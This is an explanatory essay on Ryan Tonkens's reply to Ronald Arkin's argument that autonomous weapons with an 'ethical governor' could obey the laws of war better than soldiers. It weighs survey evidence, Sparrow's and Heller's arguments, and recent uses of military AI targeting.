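# Ryan Tonkens's "The Case Against Robotic Warfare" and its reply to Ronald Arkin

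## Arkin's claim that robots could fight more ethically than soldiers

"The Case Against Robotic Warfare," a 2012 article by the philosopher Ryan Tonkens in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, is a reply to Ronald Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that armed robots could come to behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. Tonkens has some sympathy with the project and agrees that anyone who builds such machines ought to program them to behave ethically, but he finds several major problems in Arkin's position. He argues that it is unclear whether the machines could behave better than people, and that people will keep doing wrong as long as they remain in war, especially when automated warfare confronts them with complicated new ethical problems. He adds that even if robots did outperform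 soldiers in some situations, it would not follow that wars fought with them would be more ethical overall, or that lethal robots are the best protection against human misconduct.

The dispute is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decision once launched. Arkin was writing about weapons he expected to follow the Predator and Reaper drones that the United States was flying in 2010, which were not autonomous in this sense because a human operator decided when to fire.

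Tonkens and Arkin both draw on just war theory, which separates whether going to war is justified (*jus ad bellum*) from how the war is fought (*jus in bello*). A soldier can therefore fight ethically in an unjustified war. The most important rules of conduct in this debate are distinction, which permits attacks on combatants and military objects but never on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage sought. A noncombatant, in this debate, is a civilian or a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that limit how states may fight, and they give these rules legal force. A military also issues rules of engagement, which are its orders for a given mission on when troops may or must use force.

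### The argument in steps

Arkin begins with a prediction: wars will continue, and armed forces will eventually use autonomous weapons in them. The military attractions are considerable, among them longer range, greater endurance and immunity to chemical and biological weapons. What remains open is whether the machines can obey the laws of war as well as soldiers do, or better. The argument that they can runs roughly as follows:

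1. Soldiers often break the laws of war, even when they have had training in them.
2. Many of the causes lie in human psychology, and a machine need not share them.
3. Machines may also come to observe more than soldiers can, and to process it faster.
4. Autonomous weapons could therefore come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.
5. This would spare noncombatant lives and property, so the technology is worth developing.

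Arkin's standard is comparative throughout. An autonomous weapon that sometimes killed civilians unlawfully would still meet it if soldiers in similar circumstances would have committed such killings more often.

Arkin gives six reasons why machines could do better. An autonomous weapon does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain, and a commander can sacrifice it. Engineers can equip it with sensors that no soldier has, such as radar that penetrates walls. They can leave out the emotions, chiefly anger and fear, that cloud a soldier's judgement. It can avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to use new information only in ways that fit what they already believe. Arkin cites this tendency as a likely contributor to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. An autonomous weapon can also combine information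 from many sources before firing, far faster than a person can. Finally, one working with soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations, and its presence alone might improve how the soldiers behave.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Machines in 2010 already had no fear of death. Extra sensors and faster processing help only if the software can interpret the sensor data, which Arkin anticipates "despite the current state of the art". Scenario fulfillment falls somewhere in between, because a computer feels no stress but can still handle contradictory evidence badly if it is badly designed.

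Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes, drawn from the military literature, includes revenge after heavy losses, frustration, immaturity and pleasure in the power of killing, all of which a machine could plausibly lack. But it also includes unclear orders, the absence of a clearly defined enemy, and pressure from above for a high body count. These come from commanders or from the kind of war an army is fighting, so replacing soldiers with robots does not remove them.

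### The evidence about soldiers

Arkin draws his evidence of human failure from several wars. He cites a 1975 study of Vietnam veterans in which every man who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. He also cites a Second World War interview study in which only 15% of 400 men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Whether or not that figure is accurate, it fits his argument less well, because a soldier who declines to shoot breaks no law of war.

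The most important evidence is a survey of American troops in Iraq, the Office of the Surgeon General (Army)'s *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). Its main purpose was to assess the troops' mental health and the care available to them. Harben, writing for the Army in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007), noted that it was also the first survey in its series to examine ethical conduct. Between late August and early October 2006, 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines completed anonymous questionnaires, and the team held focus groups. Cooper, Newton and Yarvis report in *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* that the units' own mental health staff handed out the forms. Officials told the Associated Press that they had picked the units with the most exposure to combat (Jelinek, *Stress linked to battlefield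 misconduct*, 2007), so the respondents were not a cross-section of the force.

About 10% of soldiers and marines said that they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant damaging or destroying Iraqi property, or hitting or kicking someone, when it was not necessary. Some 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Other answers differed between the two services:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
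|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Some of these numbers are less firm than they look. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, tabulated the answers of the same 1,320 soldiers and found that 13% had damaged property and 6% had hit or kicked a noncombatant. They also found that 44% would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, where Arkin's list implies 55%. This discrepancy does not matter much to the argument, since many soldiers would not commit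 themselves to reporting a killing on either set of figures (45% on Arkin's and about 56% on the later ones). The scoring matters more, because troops rated such statements on a five-point scale and only "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as agreement. If the question about dignity and respect followed the same pattern, the 53% of soldiers who did not agree with it include some who had no firm view, so the figure does not show that a majority favoured cruelty.

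Attitudes are a poor guide to conduct. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* went further, saying that the troops who had such thoughts "did not act on them". An anonymous questionnaire cannot establish that, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the tenth of respondents who admitted to mistreating someone. The reports of conduct have weaknesses too, because soldiers may conceal what they have done for fear of discipline, and the questions left them to decide which blows were "necessary". Warner and colleagues thought that the anonymity and loose wording probably encouraged honesty, which seems reasonable, but the true rate of mistreatment remains unknown.

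The survey also measures the wrong kind of misconduct for Arkin's purpose. Its 10% figure covers damaging property and hitting or kicking civilians, whereas Arkin claims that autonomous weapons would do better mainly in deciding when to use lethal force. A high rate of such abuse is good evidence of indiscipline, and perhaps of a willingness to do worse. But it does not measure how often soldiers kill unlawfully, which is the rate an autonomous weapon would have to improve on.

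The survey more firmly supports what Arkin says about emotion. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. Later research is consistent with this. In *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013) found that misconduct was much more strongly associated with aggression (a standardised coefficient of 0.30) than with post-traumatic stress disorder (0.04). These are correlations, and the same violent events may produce both the anger and the misconduct. Still, if anger causes any of the misconduct, a weapon without anger has an advantage over soldiers.

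The evidence gives less support to Arkin's view that it is "unrealistic to expect normal human beings" to obey the laws of war on the battlefield, even with training. Warner and colleagues studied one brigade in Iraq before and after a training session of 60 to 90 minutes, in which leaders discussed film clips of ethical dilemmas with their own troops. The share of soldiers who reported needlessly damaging property was 13.6% in the sample before the training and 5.0% in the sample about three months after it. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36% to 59%. The study had no randomised control group and relied on the soldiers' own accounts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the study, which appeared a year after Arkin's article, suggests that training can improve the human conduct against which he compares robots.

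### The ethical governor

With Army funding, Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech built a prototype of what it called an ethical governor, a software component that checks each proposed lethal action against coded rules and blocks those that break them. It sits between the part of the system that proposes actions and the parts that carry them out, so every lethal action has to pass through it. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits.

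The process starts when the controller proposes an attack. For each possible target, the perception system supplies a classification, such as "combatant", and a certainty score, λ. The whole design relies on this score being accurate. Someone sets a threshold, τ, for each class of target before the mission. If λ is below τ, the weapon may not attack, though it may move to get a better look.

The governor next turns the available data into simple logical statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted area or near a hospital. It compares these with two sets of rules. It first checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if any of them applies. It then checks the obligations, which come from the mission's own rules of engagement. At least one of these must require the attack, so the weapon does not attack a lawful target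 unless an order requires it to. In symbols, an attack passes these checks only if λ ≥ τ, every rule in the set C_forbidden is false of it, and some rule in C_obligate is true of it. If a target has surrendered or been wounded, the system reclassifies it as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

An attack that passes still has to be proportionate. The software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and considers each position from which it could release that weapon. It discards any position that would violate a prohibition, estimates the casualties and structural damage from each of the others, and keeps the position with the lowest total. It then compares this expected harm with the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. The prototype allows no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and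 a high amount at level 5. If the harm is too great, the software tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

The laboratory made these values up for the demonstration. Even with better values, the governor would only apply a decision made by whoever wrote the table and assigned the target its number. They would have to decide how much civilian harm a given military advantage is worth, which is the hardest part of a proportionality judgement.

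One of the published rules illustrates this. The laws of war forbid attacks on cultural property, and the prototype expresses the prohibition as "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". In a simulation, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the controller proposes to fire. The governor records that the target has been identified with enough certainty, is within the area where attacks are permitted, and is close to a cultural landmark, since the cemetery counts as one. Both conditions of the prohibition are met, so the governor blocks the attack without needing to check the obligations. The aircraft resumes its mission, and the planning system receives the reason for the refusal.

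A programmer changed the legal rule when coding it. The law protects cultural property itself, while the coded rule protects anyone near such property, so someone has to decide what distance counts as near. In the cemetery, the change errs on the side of caution.

A second simulation tested proportionality. The aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The rules oblige it to engage enemy convoys, and none prohibits an attack outright. The software rejects release positions for a 500-pound bomb that would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and chooses one that spares both. The governor permits the strike even though the people in the taxi may die, because the necessity assigned to the convoy allows for limited collateral damage.

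In the laboratory's illustrative figures, the bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and can harm noncombatants up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile, which the aircraft also carried, has a 20% chance and can harm them up to 20 feet away. The published procedure starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first whose expected harm is acceptable, so it did not check whether a missile would have spared the taxi. The missile's low chance of success may have made it pointless anyway. But the procedure minimises harm only among the positions for a given weapon, which is less than "minimizing collateral damage" might suggest.

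The two simulations show that the software could apply its rules consistently to a scene that had already been correctly labelled. This engineering result shows that at least some of the laws of war can be put into code. But the simulations did not test human pilots on the same cemetery and convoy scenarios, so they could not show that the software behaved better than a person would have.

### The limits Arkin set

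Arkin concedes a good deal of this. He does not expect an autonomous weapon to be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield", and he calls the laboratory's first steps "very preliminary". Among the "daunting problems" he lists are turning treaties into a form that a machine can use, telling combatants from noncombatants, and making clear who is responsible when a commander sends such a weapon on a mission. He also thinks it is too early to tell whether the project will succeed. These admissions are in some tension with his statement that he is "convinced" the machines can outperform soldiers. He seems confident that this is possible in principle but unsure whether anyone will achieve it.

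Arkin has since made his conditions more explicit. In *Counterpoint* (2015), he said he did not favour lethal autonomous weapons as such. He restricted their use to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, where the system has to respect moral standards only in the situations its designers prepared it for. He has written elsewhere that if the technology cannot reduce collateral damage, "then indeed it should be banned".

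The 2010 article also deals mostly with *jus in bello*. Arkin remarks that humanity's greatest failing may be that it is on the battlefield at all, but he sets that aside to ask how armies behave once they are there. His case therefore concerns how an autonomous weapon would behave in a war already under way, not whether such weapons might make wars easier to start.

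## Whether the robots could behave better than soldiers

Tonkens's first objection is that, in 2012, it was unclear whether autonomous weapons could behave more ethically than people. He did not claim that they never could. Arkin can still hope that they will, but the objection weakens his case for developing them, because he counts their better conduct as a significant reason to do so. If nobody knows whether they would behave better, there is a reason to find out but not yet a reason to deploy them. Arkin might accept this, since the journal's summary of his 2014 paper, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, still left open how far robots could match soldiers in following the laws of war.

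In *Robots and respect* (2016), Monash University philosopher Robert Sparrow cites Tonkens's article as a critical evaluation of the advantages Arkin claims for machines. He then makes his own case for doubting them, focusing on whether a machine could tell who may lawfully be attacked.

### What the governor takes for granted

Arkin's laboratory called it a "major assumption" of the ethical governor that a weapon could identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle.

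An invented example shows how much depends on that assumption. A farmer carries a length of pipe along a road, inside the area where the mission permits attacks. The perception system classes him as a combatant with a certainty of 0.95, which is above the threshold of 0.90, so he counts as identified. No prohibition applies, because there is no hospital or cultural site nearby, and the mission's orders require attacks on enemy combatants. The software then estimates zero harm to noncombatants, because it has already counted the farmer as a combatant. Zero is acceptable for even the least important target, so the attack passes every check and the weapon kills a civilian.

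The number 0.95 can itself be misleading. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of combatants and also, by mistake, 5% of civilians. Where the two groups are equally common, 95% of the people it flags are combatants. But in a town of 1,000 adults, of whom 50 are combatants, it would flag about 48 combatants and about 48 civilians, so about half the people it flagged would be civilians. A score calibrated in the first setting would be badly wrong in the second. Engineers could correct it if they knew the proportion of combatants, but an army fighting insurgents often does not know this. The laboratory planned to update the score with intelligence from other sources, by methods "yet to be determined".

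A commander could set a high threshold for firing and have the weapon wait for a better look, since it need not protect itself. This would spare some people whose status is uncertain, but it would spare the farmer only if the extra time brought new evidence, because the weapon has already classified him with high confidence.

*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also treats correct classification as the crucial question about the governor. It notes that people, too, find classification very hard when fighters wear no uniforms, and it allows that robots might one day be statistically "better" soldiers. The difficulty of classification therefore does not show whether robots or human soldiers would do it better.

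### Why context matters

Some of the difficulty is perception. Sparrow notes that a weapon that targets armed men has to distinguish an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, in poor light and clutter, while its sensors are moving. It also has to detect and count the unarmed people nearby, including children, to assess whether an attack would be proportionate. Sparrow accepts that better computer vision might make these problems manageable.

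He thinks context is harder to judge. In many parts of the world men carry weapons as a matter of honour, so a correctly identified rifle does not make its owner a combatant. Peacekeepers and neutral troops carry weapons too, and children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. A combatant may also have become a noncombatant. A gravely wounded soldier lying apart from his comrades is not a lawful target, even if he has had no chance to surrender, but he may look like a soldier lying in ambush. Engineers could program a weapon to recognise a white flag, or armies could agree to carry electronic "surrender beacons", but neither would protect a wounded man who gives no signal.

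Judging proportionality requires still more knowledge. The number of civilian deaths an attack may justifiably cause depends on what the attack would achieve, whether there is another way to achieve it and whether the chance is likely to come again. Answering these questions requires an understanding of how the enemy will respond and what the wider campaign is for. The necessity rating that the governor relies on can become outdated as the battle changes. Sparrow finds it difficult to imagine a computer making these judgements without human-level general intelligence.

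Arkin has also suggested that a human operator could monitor the machine's reasoning and intervene, and other writers would have the weapon request instructions when it meets a case it cannot resolve. Sparrow replies that this gives up much of the speed and independence from radio links that make autonomous weapons attractive. He adds that a machine that cannot judge ethical questions reliably cannot be trusted to recognise the difficult ones. This second point seems too strong, since people often recognise a hard question they cannot answer. But a weapon that requested instructions only in cases it could not resolve would not have requested them about the farmer.

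Sparrow's deeper objection is that ethics is not a list of rules in order of priority, and that a machine could not understand why murder is a great evil. In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013), George Lucas, a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives a good reason to set this objection aside. He argues that military robots need to be safe and reliable and to follow the law and the rules of engagement, but don't need to be ethical. Arkin's claim is also about conduct, so a weapon that reliably spared noncombatants could satisfy it without understanding anything about murder.

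### Easier missions

Arkin replies mainly by narrowing the robots' task. He has proposed using autonomous weapons for room clearing, countersniper work, guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone, and high-intensity wars between states.

Sparrow accepts that in some settings autonomous weapons might even do better than people. There are few civilian targets in anti-submarine warfare, and in air-to-air combat it is relatively easy to tell military aircraft from civilian ones. Tanks and mobile artillery have distinctive shapes, and their radar and infrared signatures differ from those of cars and trucks. Sparrow reports that existing systems can make these distinctions reliably. The remaining difficulty is recognising an enemy who has surrendered or can no longer fight. A warship that is barely afloat may look the same on radar as one that is ready to fire.

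The concession, however, covers only part of Arkin's list. Sparrow's cases are easy because the targets are distinctive machines with few civilians around them, and a narrow mission can lack both features. Clearing rooms is a narrow mission, for example, but the weapon may encounter frightened families, people holding household objects and wounded fighters.

These easy cases also don't match the evidence for Arkin's argument. The troops in the 2006 survey were fighting insurgents among Iraqi civilians, and Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons are unlikely to be used ethically against insurgents or infantry in cities for the foreseeable future. The places where he thinks they could work have few civilians, so they could save fewer civilian lives there. For Arkin's humanitarian case to hold, they must succeed in at least some of the places where soldiers now do the most harm.

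### The idealised soldier

Sparrow may overestimate how well people handle the difficulties he lists. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and controls anger and fear. He replies that no such soldier exists. Decades of psychological research have shown how bias, emotion and physical limits distort human judgement, particularly in danger, and Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will in time comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do.

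Heller also argues that the law requires attackers to judge people's intentions less often than critics suppose. A soldier in uniform is normally a lawful target whatever he is thinking, so identifying him requires only recognising an object. Surrender depends on what a person does, such as laying down his weapon and raising his hands, and an attacker need not establish whether he means it. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and many of the acts that count, such as firing at troops or carrying ammunition to the front line, are visible. Heller grants that these civilians are harder to identify and that intention sometimes matters.

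This persuasively answers the claim that a weapon must always read minds, but it is a weaker answer to Sparrow's other examples. A wounded man may make no gesture to recognise, and someone still has to decide whether a man carrying a rifle through a village is taking part in the war or going home.

Heller's evidence about machines is also weaker than his evidence about people. To show that machines can recognise uniforms, he cites a system from the Chinese company Malong Technologies that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about the same as people. The system still made roughly one mistake in nineteen, and nobody was trying to hide the products it was shown. On a battlefield, a uniform may be muddy or partly hidden behind a wall, and the person wearing it may be trying to pass as a civilian.

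Heller says there is "no obvious way to compare" people with machines on perfidy, which includes pretending to surrender or to be a civilian in order to attack. He sees no reason to expect a large difference, since such tricks have fooled human soldiers for centuries. But soldiers' failures show only that the standard is low. They don't settle whether machines meet it, which is the question Tonkens raised.

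### Better than soldiers, or fully compliant

Sparrow also questions whether doing better than soldiers would be enough. Someone who deliberately or negligently killed two civilians for every ten combatants could not justify it by saying that others typically kill three. Soldiers are able and free to avoid such killings, so we can reasonably expect them to comply fully, even if they seldom do. On this view, an army that deploys a weapon it expects to break the rules can defend the decision only by citing casualty numbers.

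Sparrow credits Lucas with making this argument in 2011, but Lucas's later position is less strict. In 2013 Lucas wanted machines that operate "fully in conformance" with the law, and thought that engineers who could not build them should stop until they could. Yet the "Arkin test" he proposed requires only that a machine perform at least as well as people doing similar tasks in similar circumstances. One way to reconcile the two standards is to treat full compliance as the designers' aim and human performance as the minimum for use.

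Arkin's standard assumes that the number of noncombatants who suffer matters most, and that a wrongful death is no worse when a machine causes it. He also has to choose which soldiers to compare the robots with. If ethics training improves soldiers' conduct, a weapon that outperformed untrained troops might not outperform trained ones. Heller quotes a common definition that uses a "competent and conscientious human soldier" as the standard, which is stricter than using the average soldier.

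Sparrow has to assume that deploying a weapon known to make some mistakes is morally similar to killing civilians deliberately or negligently. This is doubtful if the commander has taken every reasonable precaution and has good evidence that any available troops would make more mistakes. A strict standard could also oblige an army to choose the option that kills more civilians. That may be tolerable when the difference is two deaths against three, but it is much harder to accept when autonomous weapons would reduce civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000, a case Heller quotes from Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser.

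Some defenders appeal to what the civilians want. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow answers that a choice between two threats to one's life is not meaningful consent. That seems right, but the preference is still evidence of which option the people at risk expect to harm them less.

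The choice of standard matters less for Tonkens's first objection, because he applies Arkin's own test of whether the machines would behave better than humans.

### How far the doubt still holds

Armies have begun to use weapons of the kind Arkin predicted. Heller reports that weapons with a fully autonomous mode have been used offensively in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and that both sides in Ukraine have used such weapons, including Russia's Lancet drone and Ukraine's Punisher. He says it is unclear whether either drone has attacked without supervision, because a person normally oversees its missions. Even confirmed autonomous attacks would not show how often the weapons chose the wrong target. SKEMA's *Can The Terminator follow the laws of war?* (2025), an explainer on the legal debate, still treats whether machines can apply the principle of distinction as an open question.

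A fair test would put soldiers and machines through the same scenarios, including armed civilians, wounded fighters and false surrenders, and the examiners would know the correct answers. It would count lawful targets missed as well as noncombatants attacked, since a weapon that never fired would otherwise get a perfect score. It would also have to put the soldiers under realistic stress, because Arkin expects much of the machines' advantage to come from their lack of fear and anger. Neither the governor's simulations nor the sorting of product photographs was such a test.

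AI has improved a great deal since Tonkens and Sparrow wrote. Current models can describe a scene and reason about its context in ways that Sparrow found difficult to imagine in a machine, so it would be rash to say that autonomous weapons cannot learn to make these judgements. But a weapon would have to make them within seconds, from imperfect sensors, about people who may be trying to deceive it. Tonkens's doubt is now much less convincing for attacks on ships, aircraft and tanks away from civilians. It remains reasonable for attacks on people in towns and villages, and Arkin most needs to answer it there.

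## Whether wars fought with robots would be more ethical overall

Tonkens would have three objections even if Arkin were right that autonomous weapons will come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. First, people would still take part in the war and do wrong, especially when automation gave them complicated new ethical problems. Tonkens considers this more important than his doubts about the machines. Second, the machines' better conduct would not show that the war as a whole was more ethical than it would have been without them. Third, armed robots might not be the best protection against human misconduct.

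### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented numbers, which are not Tonkens's, shows how these objections work. In this example, soldiers fight 1,000 engagements and commit 10 violations of the laws of war per 100 engagements, while autonomous weapons commit 4 per 100.

| Scenario | Soldiers' engagements | Robots' engagements | Total violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers only | 1,000 at 10 per 100 | none | 100 |
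| Robots take half | 500 at 10 per 100 | 500 at 4 per 100 | 70 |
| Robots take half, and fighting becomes more frequent | 750 at 10 per 100 | 750 at 4 per 100 | 105 |
| Better training, no robots | 1,000 at 6 per 100 | none | 60 |
| Better training, and robots take half | 500 at 6 per 100 | 500 at 4 per 100 | 50 |

If autonomous weapons take over half the engagements and nothing else changes, violations fall from 100 to 70, an average of 7 per 100 engagements. But armies might fight more often if they expected to lose fewer soldiers, and the benefit disappears once the number of engagements rises by about 43%. At 1,500 engagements, there are more violations than before, even though the robots still have a lower violation rate than the soldiers. The benefit would also disappear if the number of engagements stayed the same but automation made the soldiers behave worse, raising their rate from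 10 to 16 violations per 100 engagements.

The effect on the number of violations also depends on which engagements the robots take over. Suppose soldiers commit 90 of their 100 violations in towns and only 10 in open country. If autonomous weapons fight only in open country, the total cannot fall below 90, even if they never break a rule. Sparrow thought autonomous weapons were most suitable for missions like these, such as attacks on ships and tanks away from civilians.

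Tonkens writes that better conduct by machines in certain situations "says nothing about" whether warfare that includes them would be more ethical overall. Taken literally, this is too strong. If the amount of fighting and the remaining soldiers' behaviour stay the same, replacing some soldiers with better-behaved machines reduces violations. Evidence that the machines behave better should therefore make us somewhat more confident that the war would be more ethical. But we also need to know how the weapons would affect the amount of fighting and everyone else's behaviour, which no test of a single weapon can measure.

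A count of violations also leaves out whether the war is just. A state could invade its neighbour without cause while obeying every rule of conduct, and robots that complied with those rules would only help it win. But more fighting isn't always worse, since a state might use autonomous weapons to stop a massacre it would otherwise have ignored for fear of casualties.

### The people who remain

Arkin says in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020) that robots should work alongside soldiers, not replace them, so that we don't forget "how truly horrible war is". He therefore has to explain why the soldiers' conduct would not get worse, and ideally why it would improve.

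Some of the new ethical problems are easy to infer, such as knowing when to doubt a machine. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* identifies this as a continuing task for human analysts. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes a 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find targets in video and other data, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said that they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. The commander, not the software, made the decision to fire, but might never have faced it if the software had not detected the vehicle.

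Arkin himself discusses another problem, distance. Drawing on the historian Joanna Bourke, he warns that technology lets people kill with less awareness that human beings are dying, and that armies feel a "technological imperative" to make full use of new equipment. He treats this as a reason to build restraints into the weapons. A governor could block an unlawful attack ordered by a detached commander, but it would not make the commander more reluctant to order lawful ones.

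Arkin's best reply is that robots could watch soldiers and report what they do. If this cut the soldiers' rate from 10 violations per 100 engagements to 6, the total in the mixed force would fall from 70 to 50. The idea addresses a real weakness, because robots have no loyalty to the soldiers they watch, while many of the troops in the 2006 survey would not commit to reporting a comrade who killed an innocent noncombatant.

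However, the reports would help only if officers acted on them. Arkin's account of Vietnam includes combat commanders who regarded the laws of war as "unnecessary" and "unrealistic", and such commanders could ignore a robot's report as easily as a soldier's. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, Arkin also acknowledges that soldiers may not accept robots monitoring them, which could damage the cohesion of their units. In any case, a robot can monitor soldiers with cameras and a radio and doesn't need a gun, so the benefits of monitoring are a weak reason for building lethal robots, which is what Tonkens questions.

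### Removing soldiers from combat

Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, take the opposite view from Arkin and propose removing human soldiers from combat altogether, on two main conditions. The weapons must judge targets at least as well as people do, and they must carry moral programming that all parties have agreed on, such as the laws of war and the rules of engagement. They argue that armies should use such weapons exclusively if engineers can meet these conditions, but they do not argue that engineers can.

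In the illustrative calculation, this reduces violations to 40, and the number of engagements would have to rise to 2,500 before the benefit disappeared. That margin is much larger than a mixed force offers. But the calculation assumes that robots would still commit only 4 violations per 100 engagements in the hardest engagements, which a mixed force could leave to soldiers.

They also make the stronger claim that only machines can act ethically, which they borrow from Joseph Nadeau. He holds that an action is free only if the agent has prior reasons for it, that people seldom act on such reasons, and that a suitably built machine always would. But if people seldom act on reasons, it is hard to see why we should trust the people who write the laws of war, or the engineers who program the weapons to follow them. Their evidence about fatigue, stress and fear supports the more modest claim that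 soldiers' judgement is often poor in battle.

The proposal also removes people only from combat. Politicians would still decide whether to go to war, and commanders would still choose where to send the weapons and what information about the enemy to give them. Tonkens's objection about human wrongdoing would apply to fewer people, but to those with the most power.

### Harm from the whole system

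James Dawes, who directs a human rights programme at Macalester College, focuses on these institutions. Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for restrictions on autonomous weapons, published his paper *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?* (2022). He argues that atrocities generally come from systems rather than the personalities of individual soldiers. Decades of research on perpetrators have found mostly ordinary people whose training and surroundings taught them to regard others as inferior. Machines come from the same institutions and can absorb the same prejudices. Dawes's examples are civilian, including an Amazon hiring algorithm that marked women down.

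This objection to Arkin is weaker than it first appears. Arkin thinks that normal people commit war crimes under the pressures of battle, and the research Dawes cites is consistent with that. Dawes is more persuasive about how people would use the weapons. They would program and reprogram them, and a weapon that can strike more targets over a wider area lets a malicious or careless user do more harm. He adds that complex systems produce accidents, and that most harm to civilians comes from collateral damage, mistakes and the gradual acceptance of both. He gives no figures for this last claim, but if it is right, removing anger and cruelty would not prevent most of that harm.

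Dawes also argues that autonomous weapons would encourage atrocity even if they could make every necessary distinction between people, because their users would choose categories of target in advance, at a distance, and would feel less responsible for the deaths. He predicts that armies would gradually loosen the limits on the weapons, much as the blockades and bombing of cities in earlier wars prepared the way for Hiroshima. This could happen, but it is a prediction about how institutions would behave, and an army could resist it by keeping a strict governor on its weapons.

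A strike on a school in Iran illustrates how a whole targeting system can cause harm. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports over 170 dead, mostly students. The New York Times reported in March that a US military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

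Several reports describe how the mistake happened. The United States had once classified the building as a naval facility. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst flagged in 2019 that the site had changed, but used a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

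The role of AI is less clear. The military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps people choose targets and weapons. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called the initial speculation about AI wrong. According to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had named excessive use of Maven as a contributing cause, along with faulty intelligence and old images. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). These accounts are compatible if the software worked as designed and people relied on it too much.

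Maven supported human decisions rather than acting autonomously, and it had no ethical governor, so the strike does not test Arkin's design. Still, Arkin counts machines' lack of anger, fear and vengefulness as an advantage, and none of the reported causes involves those emotions. A governor that took its classifications from the same database would have treated the school as a naval facility and might well have approved the attack. A weapon able to observe the site itself might have detected the children, which is the kind of advantage Arkin expects from better sensors.

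### Whether there would be more fighting

Arkin's *Ethical Robots in Warfare* lists the objection that states may go to war more readily when they risk machines instead of soldiers, which could violate *jus ad bellum*. It also lists the objection that war without risk to one side may be unjust in itself. Arkin said that some of the objections on his list were easier to dismiss than others and that some were not unique to autonomous weapons, but he did not say which. Arkin (2011), in *Viewpoint*, again mentions that robots may lower the threshold for war, but does not answer the objection.

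One answer, in an article from E-International Relations, is that this danger has nothing to do with autonomy. A pilot who operates a drone from Las Vegas is out of the enemy's reach, so political leaders can already fight without risking that pilot's life. They can, but autonomy could still add to the danger. Remotely piloted drones need crews, whereas Arkin himself says that robots would let one soldier do the work of many. An army short of pilots could use autonomous weapons to fight in more places at once.

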